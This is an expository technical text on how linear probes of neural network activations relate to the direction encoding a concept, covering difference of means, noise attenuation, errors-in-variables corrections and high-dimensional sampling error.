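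At the minimum of logistic regression's unpenalised loss, the label minus the predicted probability is uncorrelated with every activation entry. Least squares satisfies a similar condition, with its score in place of the probability. Regressing the activations on the logistic probabilities would therefore give exactly the direction of the difference of means. The standard conversion regresses them on the scores instead, so it gives that direction exactly only in special cases, such as Gaussian groups with a shared covariance and unlimited data.

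In practice, the pattern and the difference of means are often close. Their median cosine similarity was 0.99 across the 150 probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*.

### How far raw weights mislead in brain data

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated recordings from 64 channels arranged in a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor in the upper left and upper right. The signal made up 10% of the data, the distractor 60% and random noise the rest. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each and correlated every estimate with the true signal pattern.

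| Estimate | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, penalty favouring few nonzero entries | 0.65 |
| Weights, ridge penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96–0.99 |
| Converted patterns | 0.96–0.99 |

All the probes had large weights in the upper right corner, which contained no signal. These weights were stable across datasets, so they would have passed a significance test.

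Correlation did worse than covariance because it divides by each channel's standard deviation. The strong distractor in the upper left corner inflated the standard deviation of the channels there, which made their signal look weak.

The correct answer is unknown for real recordings, but physics allows a partial check. Haufe and colleagues extracted five brain rhythms from a five-minute recording with 59 scalp electrodes, then tested how well a single electrical source inside the head could explain each rhythm's pattern and weights. The best-fitting sources had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the patterns, but only 0.27 to 0.56 with the weights.

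Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that such examples have unusually weak signals. To get realistic noise, they took a recording from electrodes inside the skull of a resting epilepsy patient and divided it into trials of two imaginary conditions. Removing bad channels and trials left 38 channels, with 60 trials of condition A and 56 of condition B. They then added an artificial signal to the condition A trials, so they knew which channels contained it. They varied the number of channels containing the signal from 2 to 38, and the signal's strength from 1 to 8 times the standard deviation of the averaged condition B trace.

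They fitted a support vector machine and multiple kernel learning, a classifier that favours solutions with few channels. The average cosine similarity between weights and signal was 0.66 for the support vector machine and 0.58 for multiple kernel learning. When they averaged over time to get one value per channel, the similarities rose to 0.84 and 0.72. Channels without a signal rarely ranked in the top ten. They sometimes ranked above channels with a signal, but mostly when that signal was weak. The researchers conclude that weights can sometimes serve as a proxy for the signal.

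The channel-level numbers are somewhat inflated because the researchers averaged the absolute values of the support vector machine's weights, and the artificial signal was never negative. Two vectors without negative entries have a cosine above zero even if they are unrelated.

A stronger signal probably helps because the sample is small. Under the noise model with unlimited data, it would make no difference, because making v longer doesn't change the direction of S⁻¹v. Each trial had 38,038 measurements (1,001 time points in 38 channels), and with only 116 trials, a plane can almost certainly separate the two conditions. A hard-margin support vector machine then points along the shortest line between the two clouds of examples. When the clouds are far apart compared with their width, that line runs nearly along the difference of means.

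The study therefore supports reading weights only when the signal is strong, the sample is small and the classifier maximises the margin. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda add that it is hard to know which case a real dataset belongs to, and that they didn't vary how noise correlates between channels. That correlation determines how far S⁻¹v lies from v.

### Shuffling each entry within a class

One proposal for removing the tilt is to destroy the correlations between activation entries before fitting the probe. The method shuffles each entry's values among the positive examples, using a different random order for each entry, then does the same for the negative examples. Each shuffled activation mixes values from many inputs. A probe fitted to the shuffled data can't use one entry to cancel noise in another, but it still gives noisier entries less weight.

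It therefore points along v only if the noise variances are equal, or in special cases such as a concept that changes a single entry. Shuffling within a class keeps the mean and variance of every entry and, with many examples, brings the covariances close to zero. The noise covariance S becomes D, a matrix with the same diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The least-squares direction changes from S⁻¹d to

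w ∝ D⁻¹d

Each entry of the difference of means is divided by that entry's noise variance. Logistic regression gives the same direction if the noise is Gaussian with the same variances in both classes.

In the two-coordinate example with correlation 0.8, both variances are 1, so shuffling recovers v exactly. This may be why the proposal looks convincing in small illustrations. If instead v = (1, 0.1) and the noise has standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, dividing by the variances gives weights proportional to (1, 10). The second entry gets ten times the weight of the first even though the concept moves it only a tenth as far, and the fitted direction is 79 degrees from v.

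Multiplying each fitted weight by the entry's noise variance would undo the division and return d, but subtracting two averages gives d directly. Shuffling is more useful for measuring how much a probe gains from correlated noise, by comparing accuracy on intact and shuffled data.

### Features that correlate with the label

The difference of means includes every feature whose average differs between the two groups. Suppose an activation has two entries, the first equal to the concept's label y and the second equal to another feature g, which is also +1 or −1. The encoding direction is (1, 0). In a dataset of 200 examples, y and g agree in 80% of cases:

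| | g = +1 | g = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| y = +1 | 80 | 20 |
| y = −1 | 20 | 80 |

The average of g is 0.6 among the positives and −0.6 among the negatives, so the difference of means is (2, 1.2), which is 31 degrees from v. More examples with the same proportions would give the same result.

The probe can do better here. With independent noise of variance 0.1 in each entry, the least-squares weights are only 4.6 degrees from v, because the first entry predicts the label so well that g adds little. With noise of variance 1, the angle is 20 degrees. If g always agreed with y, no method could separate g from y with these data.

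Even a weak correlation between g and y can turn the estimate well away from v if g is strong. If g agrees with y in only 55% of cases but moves activations ten times as far as the concept does, it contributes as much to the difference of means as the concept itself, so the estimate is (2, 2), which is 45 degrees from v. Haufe and colleagues describe this problem in scalp recordings, where a large artefact that correlates slightly with the task can dominate the covariances. They see this as a reason to look at correlations, which shrink the contribution of channels with large variance.

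Language-model data often contain such features. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) probes how models resolve an instruction hierarchy. Its best probe of Llama-3.1-8B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, but surface features of the prompts alone reached about 0.80, so the paper compares probes with this surface baseline instead of with chance. The same overlap affects directions, because the difference of means will generally include any of those surface features that the activations represent linearly.

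If g has been recorded, one remedy is to regress each activation entry on both y and g. In the two-entry example, the coefficients for y are then (1, 0), as desired. But *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) warns that the coefficients of a forward model are also hard to interpret. When predictors correlate, each coefficient depends on which other predictors the model includes, and regularization penalties make interpretation harder.

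Forward models can't separate correlated processes, which weakens the claim that forward parameters show where the signal lies. Haufe and colleagues accept this limitation, but reply that a forward model at least highlights only channels that depend statistically on the signal, while a backward model also puts weight on channels that don't. Both points are correct. A forward parameter shows that an activation entry varies with the label, but not that the concept causes the variation.

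### What balanced and paired data repair

Balancing the data removes the contribution of g by making g = +1 equally common in both classes. In the 200-example dataset, one can keep 20 examples from each of the four cells and discard the other 120. The difference of means is then (2, 0) on average. Another method, which doesn't discard any examples, is to compute the difference separately for g = +1 and g = −1 and average the two results.

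Balancing works only for features that somebody has thought of and recorded. Paired data can also remove the effects of features nobody has named. Each pair consists of two inputs that differ in the concept and, ideally, in nothing else. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the features the two inputs share, as long as those features add to the activation independently of the concept.

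Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* to find the direction that encodes an image's background. They placed each of 64 birds on both a land and a water background and averaged the differences between each pair's activations. Both images in a pair show the same bird, so its species can't correlate with the background.

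The average difference between paired activations includes everything the edit changes, not only the concept. For example, inserting "not" to make true sentences false also makes them longer and adds a negation. Using "not" to make equally many false sentences true would balance out these two changes. If the concept changes activations differently in different contexts, the average also depends on which contexts the researcher chose.

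Neither remedy makes a probe's weights point along v. Balancing removes the correlation between g and the label, but g still varies within each class, so it is still part of the noise.

### Concepts that change the spread

A concept can change activations without changing their mean. Suppose an activation entry is 0 when the concept is absent, and +1 or −1 with equal chance when it is present. The mean is zero in both cases, so the difference of means is also zero, even though the square of the entry is 1 exactly when the concept is present. A linear probe fails too, because with unlimited data and equal means, both least squares and logistic regression assign zero weight to every entry.

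Fel and colleagues found a similar case in DINOv2, an image model, while they trained it to classify birds. At one layer they applied LEACE, an erasure method that makes the mean activations for land and water backgrounds equal. A linear probe refitted at that layer had an AUROC of only 0.59, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. The covariances of the two groups were oriented differently, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. A near-zero difference of means is therefore poor evidence that a layer contains no information about a concept.

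Unequal covariances also matter when the means do differ. The formula S⁻¹v assumes that both classes have the same S. If the positives have covariance S₊ and the negatives S₋, least squares uses their average, weighted by the number of examples in each class. For Gaussian classes, logistic regression also learns a direction of the form

w ∝ (k₊S₊ + k₋S₋)⁻¹d

but its weights k₊ and k₋ are each class's share of the examples times the average of p(1 − p) within that class, where p is the predicted probability. This average is largest for the class about which the probe is less certain, so that class's noise has more influence on the direction than its share of the examples would suggest. Converting these weights with the total covariance no longer gives the difference of means exactly, even with unlimited data. The difference of means itself doesn't depend on either covariance, and with balanced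 data it still estimates the average shift that the concept causes.

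## What added noise does to the fitted weights

Some noise has a single identifiable source, such as rounding error from compression or noise that experimenters inject. The probe then receives x + u, where x is the clean activation, which already varies with the label and other features, and u is the added noise. Let u have mean zero and covariance matrix U, and let it be independent of x and the label.

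The natural baseline is β, the coefficients that least squares would learn from unlimited clean activations. Adding noise to the activations shrinks the fitted coefficients and usually changes their direction, and collecting more examples prevents neither effect.

### Shrinkage with a single entry

Suppose an activation has only one entry, with variance c, and the noise adds variance q. The least-squares weight is the covariance between input and label divided by the variance of the input. The noise is unrelated to the label, so the covariance stays at cβ, but the variance rises from c to c + q. The fitted weight is therefore

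w = β · c / (c + q)

The fraction c/(c + q) is the attenuation factor. It is 0.99 when the noise's standard deviation is a tenth of the clean entry's, 0.90 when it is a third, and 0.5 when the two are equal. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2024) derives the factor for astronomers who infer the properties of stars from noisy spectra. The factor doesn't depend on the sample size, so more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias.

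A more flexible model has the same problem. A follow-up paper, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2025), trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 1,000 noisy samples of the line y = 2x. The network's predictions shrank towards the mean by the same factor as those of linear regression, and none of the tested penalties on squared weights undid the shrinkage.

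Unlike errors in the inputs, errors in a continuous output y don't bias the slope if they are independent of everything else, though they do make it less precise. Errors in class labels can't be independent of the true label, because a wrong label is always the opposite of the right one. If annotators flip a random share r of the labels, every weight is multiplied by 1 − 2r. Flipping 10% of the labels shrinks all the weights to 0.8 of their size without changing their direction.

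### Rotation with several entries

With several entries, least squares requires that the covariance matrix of the inputs, multiplied by the weights, equals the covariance between the inputs and the label. Let C be the total covariance matrix of the clean activations. Adding the noise changes this matrix to C + U and leaves the covariance with the label at Cβ, so (C + U)w = Cβ, or

w = (C + U)⁻¹Cβ

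The lasso adds a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. *Measurement Error in Lasso* (Sørensen, Frigessi and Thoresen, 2012) proves that as the sample grows and the penalty becomes negligible, the lasso's weights approach the same biased vector.

Noise of equal strength in every direction can rotate the weights. Suppose the clean entries are uncorrelated with variances 4 and 1, the noise-free coefficients β are (1, 1), and the noise adds variance 1 to each entry. The attenuation factors are 4/5 and 1/2, so the fit is (0.8, 0.5), which is 13 degrees from β. The second coefficient shrinks more because the noise variance equals the second entry's clean variance but is only a quarter of the first's.

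Correlation between entries can make the rotation much larger. Suppose both clean entries have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and noise of variance 1 affects only the first entry. The table shows the fitted weights for three choices of β.

| Noise-free coefficients β | Fitted weights |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.26, 0.59) |
| (1, 0.5) | (0.26, 1.09) |
| (1, −0.5) | (0.26, 0.09) |

The first weight falls to about a quarter of its original value. The second weight also changes, even though the second entry has no added noise, because the probe now uses that entry as a less noisy substitute for the first. In the top row, the second weight rises from zero to more than twice the first, and the fitted direction is 66 degrees from β. In the bottom row, the second weight changes sign.

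The first weight shrinks by more than the half that the one-entry formula predicts. According to *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025), the attenuation factor depends on the part of an input's variance that the other inputs cannot predict. In the example that part is 0.36, so the factor is 0.36/1.36, or 0.26. Activations can have thousands of correlated entries, and if the others predict 99% of one entry's variance, adding noise with only 1% of the entry's variance halves its weight.

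The direction stays the same only if Uβ and Cβ point the same way. This happens, for instance, when U is a multiple of C, so that the noise has the same shape as the activations. If U is half of C, every weight shrinks to two thirds of its size.

### Being right on average and predicting well

For a fixed clean activation x, the noise u averages to zero, so the score β·(x + u) from the noise-free coefficients β averages to the correct value, β·x. The fitted weights w give an average score of w·x, which is usually too close to zero, but they predict the label better from a single noisy activation.

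A case with one entry shows why. Let the clean entry and the noise both be Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1, and let β = 1. If the noisy entry is 2, the clean value is 1 on average, because the noise is usually positive when the noisy entry is high. Using β treats the noisy entry as if it were the clean value, which adds 1 to the average squared error of the clean probe, while the fitted weight of 0.5 adds only 0.5.

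*Causal Dantzig* (Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2017) explains when this bias matters. The attenuated coefficient by definition gives the best linear prediction from the noisy input, so someone who only wants predictions can ignore the bias. Someone who uses it to estimate what happens when the clean variable changes will underestimate the effect. In the paper's setting the input causes the output, whereas an activation doesn't cause its label. The probe's weights are still wrong in a similar way if they are meant to describe how the clean network's score responds to a change in x.

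The bias doesn't hurt prediction as long as the noise on new activations has the same covariance as the noise during fitting. Uniform shrinkage doesn't affect classification, because halving both w and b leaves the sign of every score the same. Rotation changes which examples the probe classifies correctly, but it is part of the best linear adjustment to noisy inputs.

The bias can mislead people who interpret the weights. Someone who saw the weights (0.8, 0.5) might conclude that the first entry matters more to the concept, even though both entries have the same coefficient in the clean network. Comparing weights between layers, or between a network and its compressed version, has the same problem, because a smaller weight may reflect more noise rather than a weaker relationship with the label.

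### Muted probabilities

When a logistic probe applies even β to noisy activations, its scores are right on average but its probabilities are not. Suppose the clean score is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, and noise changes it to 0 or 4 with equal chance. The probabilities are then 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) flattens as it approaches 1, so the lower score reduces the probability by more than the higher score raises it.

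If the noise makes the score Gaussian with mean m and variance s², the average probability has no simple exact formula, but a good approximation is

average probability ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, derives it by replacing the logistic function σ(z) with Φ(z√(π/8)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The two functions have the same value and slope at z = 0 and stay close elsewhere. Φ(z√(π/8)) is also the probability that a random Gaussian threshold with mean zero and variance 8/π lies below z.

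Now let the score z be random too. The threshold minus the score has mean −m and variance 8/π + s², so the threshold lies below the score with probability Φ(m/√(8/π + s²)). Converting Φ back to σ with the same approximation gives the formula.

For m = 2 and s² = 4, the formula gives an average probability of 0.777, compared with 0.88 without noise. Numerical integration gives 0.775. According to *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025), converting Φ back to σ is optional but improves the approximation in practice. In this example, stopping at Φ gives 0.783. *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (2017) derives the same formula differently, with 3/π² in place of π/8, which gives 0.79.

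Fitting a logistic probe to noisy activations makes its predictions less confident. In the two-coordinate example from earlier, where v = (1, 0) and the noise within each group has unit variances and correlation 0.8, the optimal logistic weights are (5.56, −4.44). Adding independent noise of variance 1 to each entry reduces them to (1.19, −0.48). For an activation at v, the predicted probability falls from 0.996 to 0.77. Each probability is correct for the activations on which that probe was fitted, because the added noise makes an activation at v more likely to have come from the other group.

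### Added noise acts as a ridge penalty

When the added noise has the same variance q in every direction, so that U = qI, it has the same effect on a least-squares probe as a ridge penalty. On one example, the noisy probe's error is (y − w·x − b) − w·u. Squaring it and averaging over the noise removes the cross term, as before, and leaves

(y − w·x − b)² + q|w|²

Minimising the noisy loss is the same as minimising the clean loss plus a ridge penalty q|w|², where |w|² is the squared length of w. Both give the fitted weights (C + qI)⁻¹Cβ.

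For a linear probe, adding noise is exactly equivalent to adding the penalty if the loss is averaged over every value the noise could take, whatever the noise's size or distribution. Drawing the noise once for each example only approximates that average. Drawing new noise on each pass through the data approximates it more closely, and using the penalty directly requires no sampling.

The general result is due to Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*; Tikhonov regularisation is a family of penalties that includes ridge. For a network with a curved output function f(x), expanding f around the clean input shows that small noise changes the average squared loss on an example to approximately

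(y − f)² + q|∇f|² − q(y − f)·(sum of the second derivatives of f)

where ∇f, the gradient, lists the slopes of f with respect to each input. The last term can be negative without limit, so it is dangerous to minimise directly. Bishop showed that, for the purpose of training, a penalty that contains only first derivatives is enough. Near the minimum, the errors y − f average to almost zero at each input, which makes the last term negligible. As the survey *Quantum machine learning* (2017) notes, the equivalence for networks holds only up to the order of the noise variance. A linear probe has a constant gradient, w, and no second derivatives, so the approximation becomes exact.

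For logistic loss, Wager and colleagues approximate the penalty on each example as ½p(1 − p)q|w|². Gaussian noise also keeps the weights finite when a plane separates the clean training examples, because the noise can take any value and so makes the two groups overlap.

The equivalence also explains why the penalties Ting tried could not undo the attenuation. In a linear model, a ridge penalty has the same effect as more input noise, so it shrinks the coefficients further. His predictions barely changed, presumably because the penalties were weak compared with the variance of the data.

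### From the readout direction to the encoding direction

Adding noise thus moves the weights away from β, but it can move them closer to the encoding direction v. In the two-coordinate example, β is a multiple of (1, −0.8), which is 38.7 degrees from v. Adding independent noise of variance q to each coordinate changes the fitted direction to (1 + q, −0.8). The table shows the effect of increasing q, and its accuracies assume Gaussian noise and equally common labels.

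| Added noise variance | Angle from v | Angle from β | Accuracy on clean activations | Accuracy with the added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.7° | 0° | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 1 | 21.8° | 16.9° | 91.7% | 78.0% |
| 9 | 4.6° | 34.1° | 85.7% | 62.4% |
| Limit as q grows | 0° | 38.7° | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The original noise was correlated, so a probe did better by using the second entry to cancel errors in the first. Independent noise can't be cancelled this way, and each additional weight adds more of it to the score. As the independent noise grows much larger than the correlated noise, the best weights become proportional to how far the concept moves each entry.

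Under the noise model with unlimited data, adding more isotropic noise never increases the angle between w and v. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and holds for any number of entries and any noise covariance S. The added noise also shortens w. In the table's example, the length of the least-squares weights falls from 0.94 without added noise to 0.40 with a variance of 1 and 0.09 with a variance of 9.

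As described earlier, increasing the ridge penalty moves the weights along this same path, towards the difference of means. The path therefore doesn't end at v if another feature correlates with the label.

If the added noise differs between directions, the fitted direction usually stays tilted away from v even when the noise is large. As the added noise's covariance U grows, the fitted direction approaches U⁻¹v, regardless of the original noise. Rounding error is often unequal in this way because formats such as bfloat16 round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so entries with large values receive more noise.

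### Heavily corrupted inputs and nearest-class-mean networks

Nonlinear networks also move towards the class means when their training inputs are very noisy. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026, earlier titled *Learning from almost nothing*), Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues trained networks on three sets of small greyscale images: handwritten digits, Japanese characters and clothing. They replaced each training pixel with a random value with probability p, kept the labels correct and tested on clean images. With 75% of pixels replaced, a person can hardly recognise the pictures, but the networks still classified 80–90% of clean digits and 70–80% of the other clean images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

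To explain this, the researchers analysed extremely wide networks, for which theory gives an explicit formula for the trained output. They found that, under heavy corruption, the part of the output that distinguishes the classes is proportional to

x·(μᵢ − μ)

where x is the test image, μᵢ is the mean of the clean training images in class i, and μ is the mean over all classes. The network picks the class with the largest value. With two classes, the comparison depends only on x·(μ₊ − μ₋), so the decision follows the difference of means.

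When inputs are almost pure noise, training examples differ usefully only in their labels, so a weak signal first acts by adding up what the examples in each class have in common. A linear probe is a special case of this. When the noise variance q is much larger than every variance in C, the matrix (C + qI)⁻¹ is close to I/q, and the weights become proportional to Cβ, which points along the difference of the class means.

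The theory assumes very wide networks, inputs with many entries, and noise that is independent and identically distributed across entries. It also keeps only the leading effect of the surviving signal. Tahmassebpur and colleagues checked it on networks with 2,048 units per layer, trained with squared loss on 4,000 images. After they fitted two constants for each dataset, the formula matched the networks' average outputs almost exactly at 97% corruption, but the match was noticeably worse below about 90%.

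Replacing 90% of the pixels adds an extreme amount of noise. It leaves a tenth of the signal's amplitude on average, and with inputs scaled as in the theory, the noise has about 100 times the signal's variance. Rounding in a compressed network would normally add far less. With 90% of the pixels replaced, random fluctuations can also obscure the class means. The theory predicts that the ratio of signal to fluctuation is proportional to (1 − p)² times the number of examples per class, where p is the fraction of pixels replaced. Raising p from 90% to 95% therefore requires four times as many examples to keep the same ratio.

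The researchers trained whole networks on noisy images, not probes on the activations of a network trained on clean data. For a linear probe, the formula for w already gives the result. The paper adds evidence that a nonlinear probe trained on very noisy activations would probably simplify in the same way. When the researchers also corrupted the test images, accuracy was highest for networks trained with about the same corruption, as expected of a predictor that adapts to its noise.

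### Recovering the noise-free coefficients

Statisticians have several methods for recovering β from noisy inputs. The most direct one subtracts U from the observed covariance matrix, which leaves C, and then solves for β as if the data were clean.

Regression calibration reaches the same result by changing the activations. It replaces each noisy activation, measured from the overall mean, with the best linear guess of the clean one,

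C(C + U)⁻¹(x + u)

and then fits the probe as usual. With one entry and equal clean and noise variances, the method halves every reading, which doubles the fitted weight and exactly offsets the attenuation. For least squares the correction is exact with unlimited data. For logistic regression it is usually approximate, because the remaining uncertainty about the clean activation mutes the probabilities. Regression calibration needs to know U, and it usually obtains C by subtraction.

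Simulation-extrapolation makes the noise worse on purpose to learn how the weights respond to it. Nghiem and Potgieter (2018), in *Simulation—Selection—Extrapolation*, describe the steps:

1. Add further Gaussian noise with covariance kU to the noisy activations, for several positive values of k.
2. Fit the weights at each k, repeating with fresh noise and averaging the results.
3. Fit a curve to each weight as a function of k.
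4. Extend the curve back to k = −1, where the total noise covariance, (1 + k)U, is zero.

In the earlier example with clean variances 4 and 1, the weights are (0.80, 0.50) at k = 0, (0.67, 0.33) at k = 1 and (0.57, 0.25) at k = 2. Fitting a commonly used quadratic curve and extending it to k = −1 gives (0.97, 0.75). The angle from β falls from 13 degrees to about 7. A curve of the form a + b/(c + k), which Nghiem and Potgieter also list, would recover (1, 1) exactly because the weights in this example follow that form. The method works with many kinds of model, but it needs U to generate the extra noise.

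Total least squares treats both the inputs and the output as uncertain. Ordinary least squares measures each example's error only along the label axis, whereas total least squares also allows the input to move. One version minimises the average of

(y − w·(x + u) − b)² / (r + w·Uw)

where r is the variance of the label around the clean probe's predictions. With one input, this is Deming regression, and Ting points out that it needs the size of the errors in both the input and the output. Strictly, only their ratio matters, so U need only be known up to a multiple of r.

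The right value of r is hard to determine for a probe. It includes everything that clean activations can't predict linearly, so it is large even when every label is correct. Setting r to zero because the labels have no errors makes the weights too large. For example, if a clean entry has mean +1 or −1 depending on the label, and variance 1 within each group, β is 0.5, but setting r to zero gives 1.

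Some methods avoid U by using repeated measurements. If two noisy copies of an input have independent errors, their covariance is c, the variance of the clean input. Dividing one copy's covariance with the label by c then gives β. Social scientists often use this instrumental-variable approach with two separate sets of survey questions. But Jerzak and Jessee show that it overcorrects if the noisy measurements have been rescaled to unit variance. When the clean and noise variances are equal, rescaling changes the attenuation factor from 0.5 to 0.71, and the usual correction turns 0.71 into 1.41 instead of 1. The same problem would arise when applying this correction to a probe fitted on standardised activations.

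### Why the noise covariance is rarely known for activations

Correcting the weights with a wrong value of U can be worse than leaving them alone. In the example where the noise has variance 1 and the fitted direction is 13 degrees from β, assuming a variance of 0.5 leaves an error of 8 degrees. Assuming 1.5 subtracts too much, and the corrected direction ends up 15 degrees from β on the other side. Assuming 2 leaves the second entry with no variance, and the method fails. Brown, Weaver and Wolfson (2017) mention in *MEBoost* that, with finite samples, subtracting even the correct U can leave an invalid covariance matrix, one that implies a negative variance in some direction.

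Woolsey and Huang (2025) observe in *Debiased inference in error-in-variable problems with non-Gaussian measurement error* that researchers usually have to estimate the noise from repeated measurements or outside data. A nutritionist, for example, can ask someone about their diet on several days and treat the differences as error. Repeated measurements don't help with a deterministic network, because the same input produces the same activations every time.

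A researcher could run the network on several paraphrases of a statement and treat the variation between them as noise. But the result depends on what the researcher allows to vary, and the mathematics doesn't determine which choice is right. Paraphrases keep the topic fixed, so their covariance doesn't include variation between topics. If the researcher also varied the topic, U would change, and so would the definitions of a clean activation and of β.

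U also contains many unknowns, about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances for activations with 4,096 entries. Assuming that the noise is independent across entries leaves only 4,096 variances, but there is little reason to believe that assumption for noise that has passed through earlier layers, since each layer mixes its inputs.

Noise from compression is a partial exception, because an engineer can measure it by running the original and compressed networks on the same inputs and subtracting their activations. The difference may depend on the clean activation, which would break the independence assumption behind all these corrections. An engineer who has clean activations can also fit the probe to them and obtain β directly. Correction is therefore useful mainly when there are enough clean activations to estimate U but too few to fit a probe, or when the noise was injected with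 a known covariance and nobody kept the clean activations.

A successful correction can also move the weights further from the encoding direction v. In the two-coordinate example with added noise of variance 1, recovering β perfectly increases the angle between the weights and v from 21.8 to 38.7 degrees. The difference of means needs no correction, because zero-mean noise doesn't bias it.

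## Errors from too few examples in many dimensions

A probe fitted to a finite sample can point away from v for two reasons. First, the noise covariance S tilts the direction from v to S⁻¹v, and this tilt remains however many examples there are. Second, the sample's means and covariances differ from the true ones, which adds random error. This error shrinks as the sample grows, but activations have thousands of entries, so even a thousand examples can leave the direction tens of degrees off.

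In this section, n is the number of examples, d is the number of entries in an activation, and D is the distance between the two true class means.

### Random error in the difference of means

Isotropic noise is the simplest case, because S then causes no tilt and all the error is random. Suppose the noise has variance s² in every entry, and half of the n examples contain the concept. The mean of each half has a sampling variance of 2s²/n in each entry, so the estimated difference of means is 2v plus a random error vector with variance 4s²/n in each entry.

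The error in each entry is small, but it adds up over d entries to a squared length of about 4ds²/n. In many dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. The true difference (length D) and the error therefore form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, with the estimate as the long side, so

squared cosine with v ≈ D² / (D² + 4ds²/n)

With D = 4, s = 1, d = 4,096 and 1,000 examples, the error has a squared length of 16.4, slightly more than D² = 16, so the estimate is 45 degrees from v. A concept that affects all entries equally moves each one by 0.0625, while the sampling error in each entry has a standard deviation of 0.063.

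For Gaussian noise, the probe's accuracy on new examples is Φ(Dc/(2s)), where c is the cosine between the probe's direction and v, and Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

| Examples | Cosine with v | Angle from v | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 73° | 72.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 45° | 92.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 18° | 97.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 6° | 97.7% |
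| Unlimited | 1 | 0° | 97.7% |

The learned direction is 45 degrees off, even though its accuracy of 92.0% is close to the optimum of 97.7%. Accuracy on the training examples is an even worse guide to the error in direction. Each training example contributes its own noise to the class mean, which raises its own score, so the direction fitted to 1,000 examples classifies about 99.8% of them correctly.

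If the noise variance differs between entries, or the noise is correlated across them, the sum of the entries' variances replaces ds² in the formula. The approximation is then less accurate, especially when most of the variance lies in a few directions.

### The cost of estimating the noise covariance

Least squares multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of a covariance matrix estimated from the same examples. Estimating the matrix adds a second random error, which can be much larger than the error in the difference of means.

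Suppose again that the noise has variance 1 in every direction, so the correct matrix S is the identity and inverting it should change nothing. With 4,096 entries and 10,000 examples, chance alone makes the variances in the sample covariance matrix range from about 0.13 to 2.7. Inverting this matrix multiplies the component along the lowest-variance direction by almost 8 and shrinks the component along the highest-variance direction to about a third. For isotropic noise, the net effect is to multiply the cosine with v by √(1 − d/n). With 10,000 examples, the cosine falls from 0.95 to 0.73, and accuracy falls from 97.2% to 92.8%.

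Real noise has structure, so the inverse also has some benefit. Suppose the 4,096 entries form 2,048 pairs, and the noise in each pair has unit variances and a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier two-coordinate example. The concept moves the first entry of every pair by the same amount, and D is still 4.

| Examples | Difference of means: angle from v | Accuracy | Least squares: angle from v | Accuracy |
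|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 24° | 95.8% | 67° | 91.4% |
| 10,000 | 18° | 96.8% | 50° | 99.4% |
| Unlimited | 0° | 97.7% | 39° | over 99.9% |

The last row shows only the persistent tilt, while the rows above it also include random error. At 5,000 examples the least-squares probe is worse in both accuracy and angle from v. At 10,000 it is the better classifier, because it now estimates the correlations well enough to cancel noise, but it is still 50 degrees from v.

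Least squares without a penalty fails as n falls towards d. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020) analyses a related problem, in which the labels follow a linear rule, and finds that the error rate of unpenalised least squares reaches 50% when n = d. Below that point the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, and software usually returns the shortest of the many weight vectors that fit the labels exactly. Shen, Minsker and Ndaoud show in *Minimax Supervised Clustering in the Anisotropic Gaussian Mixture Model* that linear discriminant analysis, which also relies on the inverse covariance matrix, is suboptimal in high dimensions when judged by worst-case error.

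One way to reduce these errors is to ignore the correlations between entries. *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) compares Fisher's method with a rule that treats all entries as independent, so it only divides each entry of the difference of means by that entry's variance. When the number of entries grows faster than the number of examples, the simpler rule does much better under broad conditions, even though its independence assumption is false.

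The Kantorovich inequality used earlier limits the loss from falsely assuming that the entries are uncorrelated. Let κ be the largest variance along any direction divided by the smallest, after every entry is rescaled to unit variance. With unlimited data, a probe that ignores the correlations keeps at least 2√κ/(κ + 1) of the best possible separation, meaning the mean score divided by its standard deviation. The paired example has κ = 9, so the bound is 0.6, which the example attains exactly. The loss is therefore limited if κ is moderate, whereas inverting a badly estimated matrix can reduce accuracy to chance.

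The independence rule still gives a readout direction, and dividing by the variances can turn its weights far from v, as described earlier for shuffling.

### Separable data and the maximum margin

A plane can separate almost any two groups of examples if their activations have enough entries. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) cites a classical result that, when the number of examples n and the number of entries d are both large, this holds for points in general position as long as n is below 2d. A probe on activations with 4,096 entries could therefore reach perfect training accuracy on about 8,000 examples with random labels.

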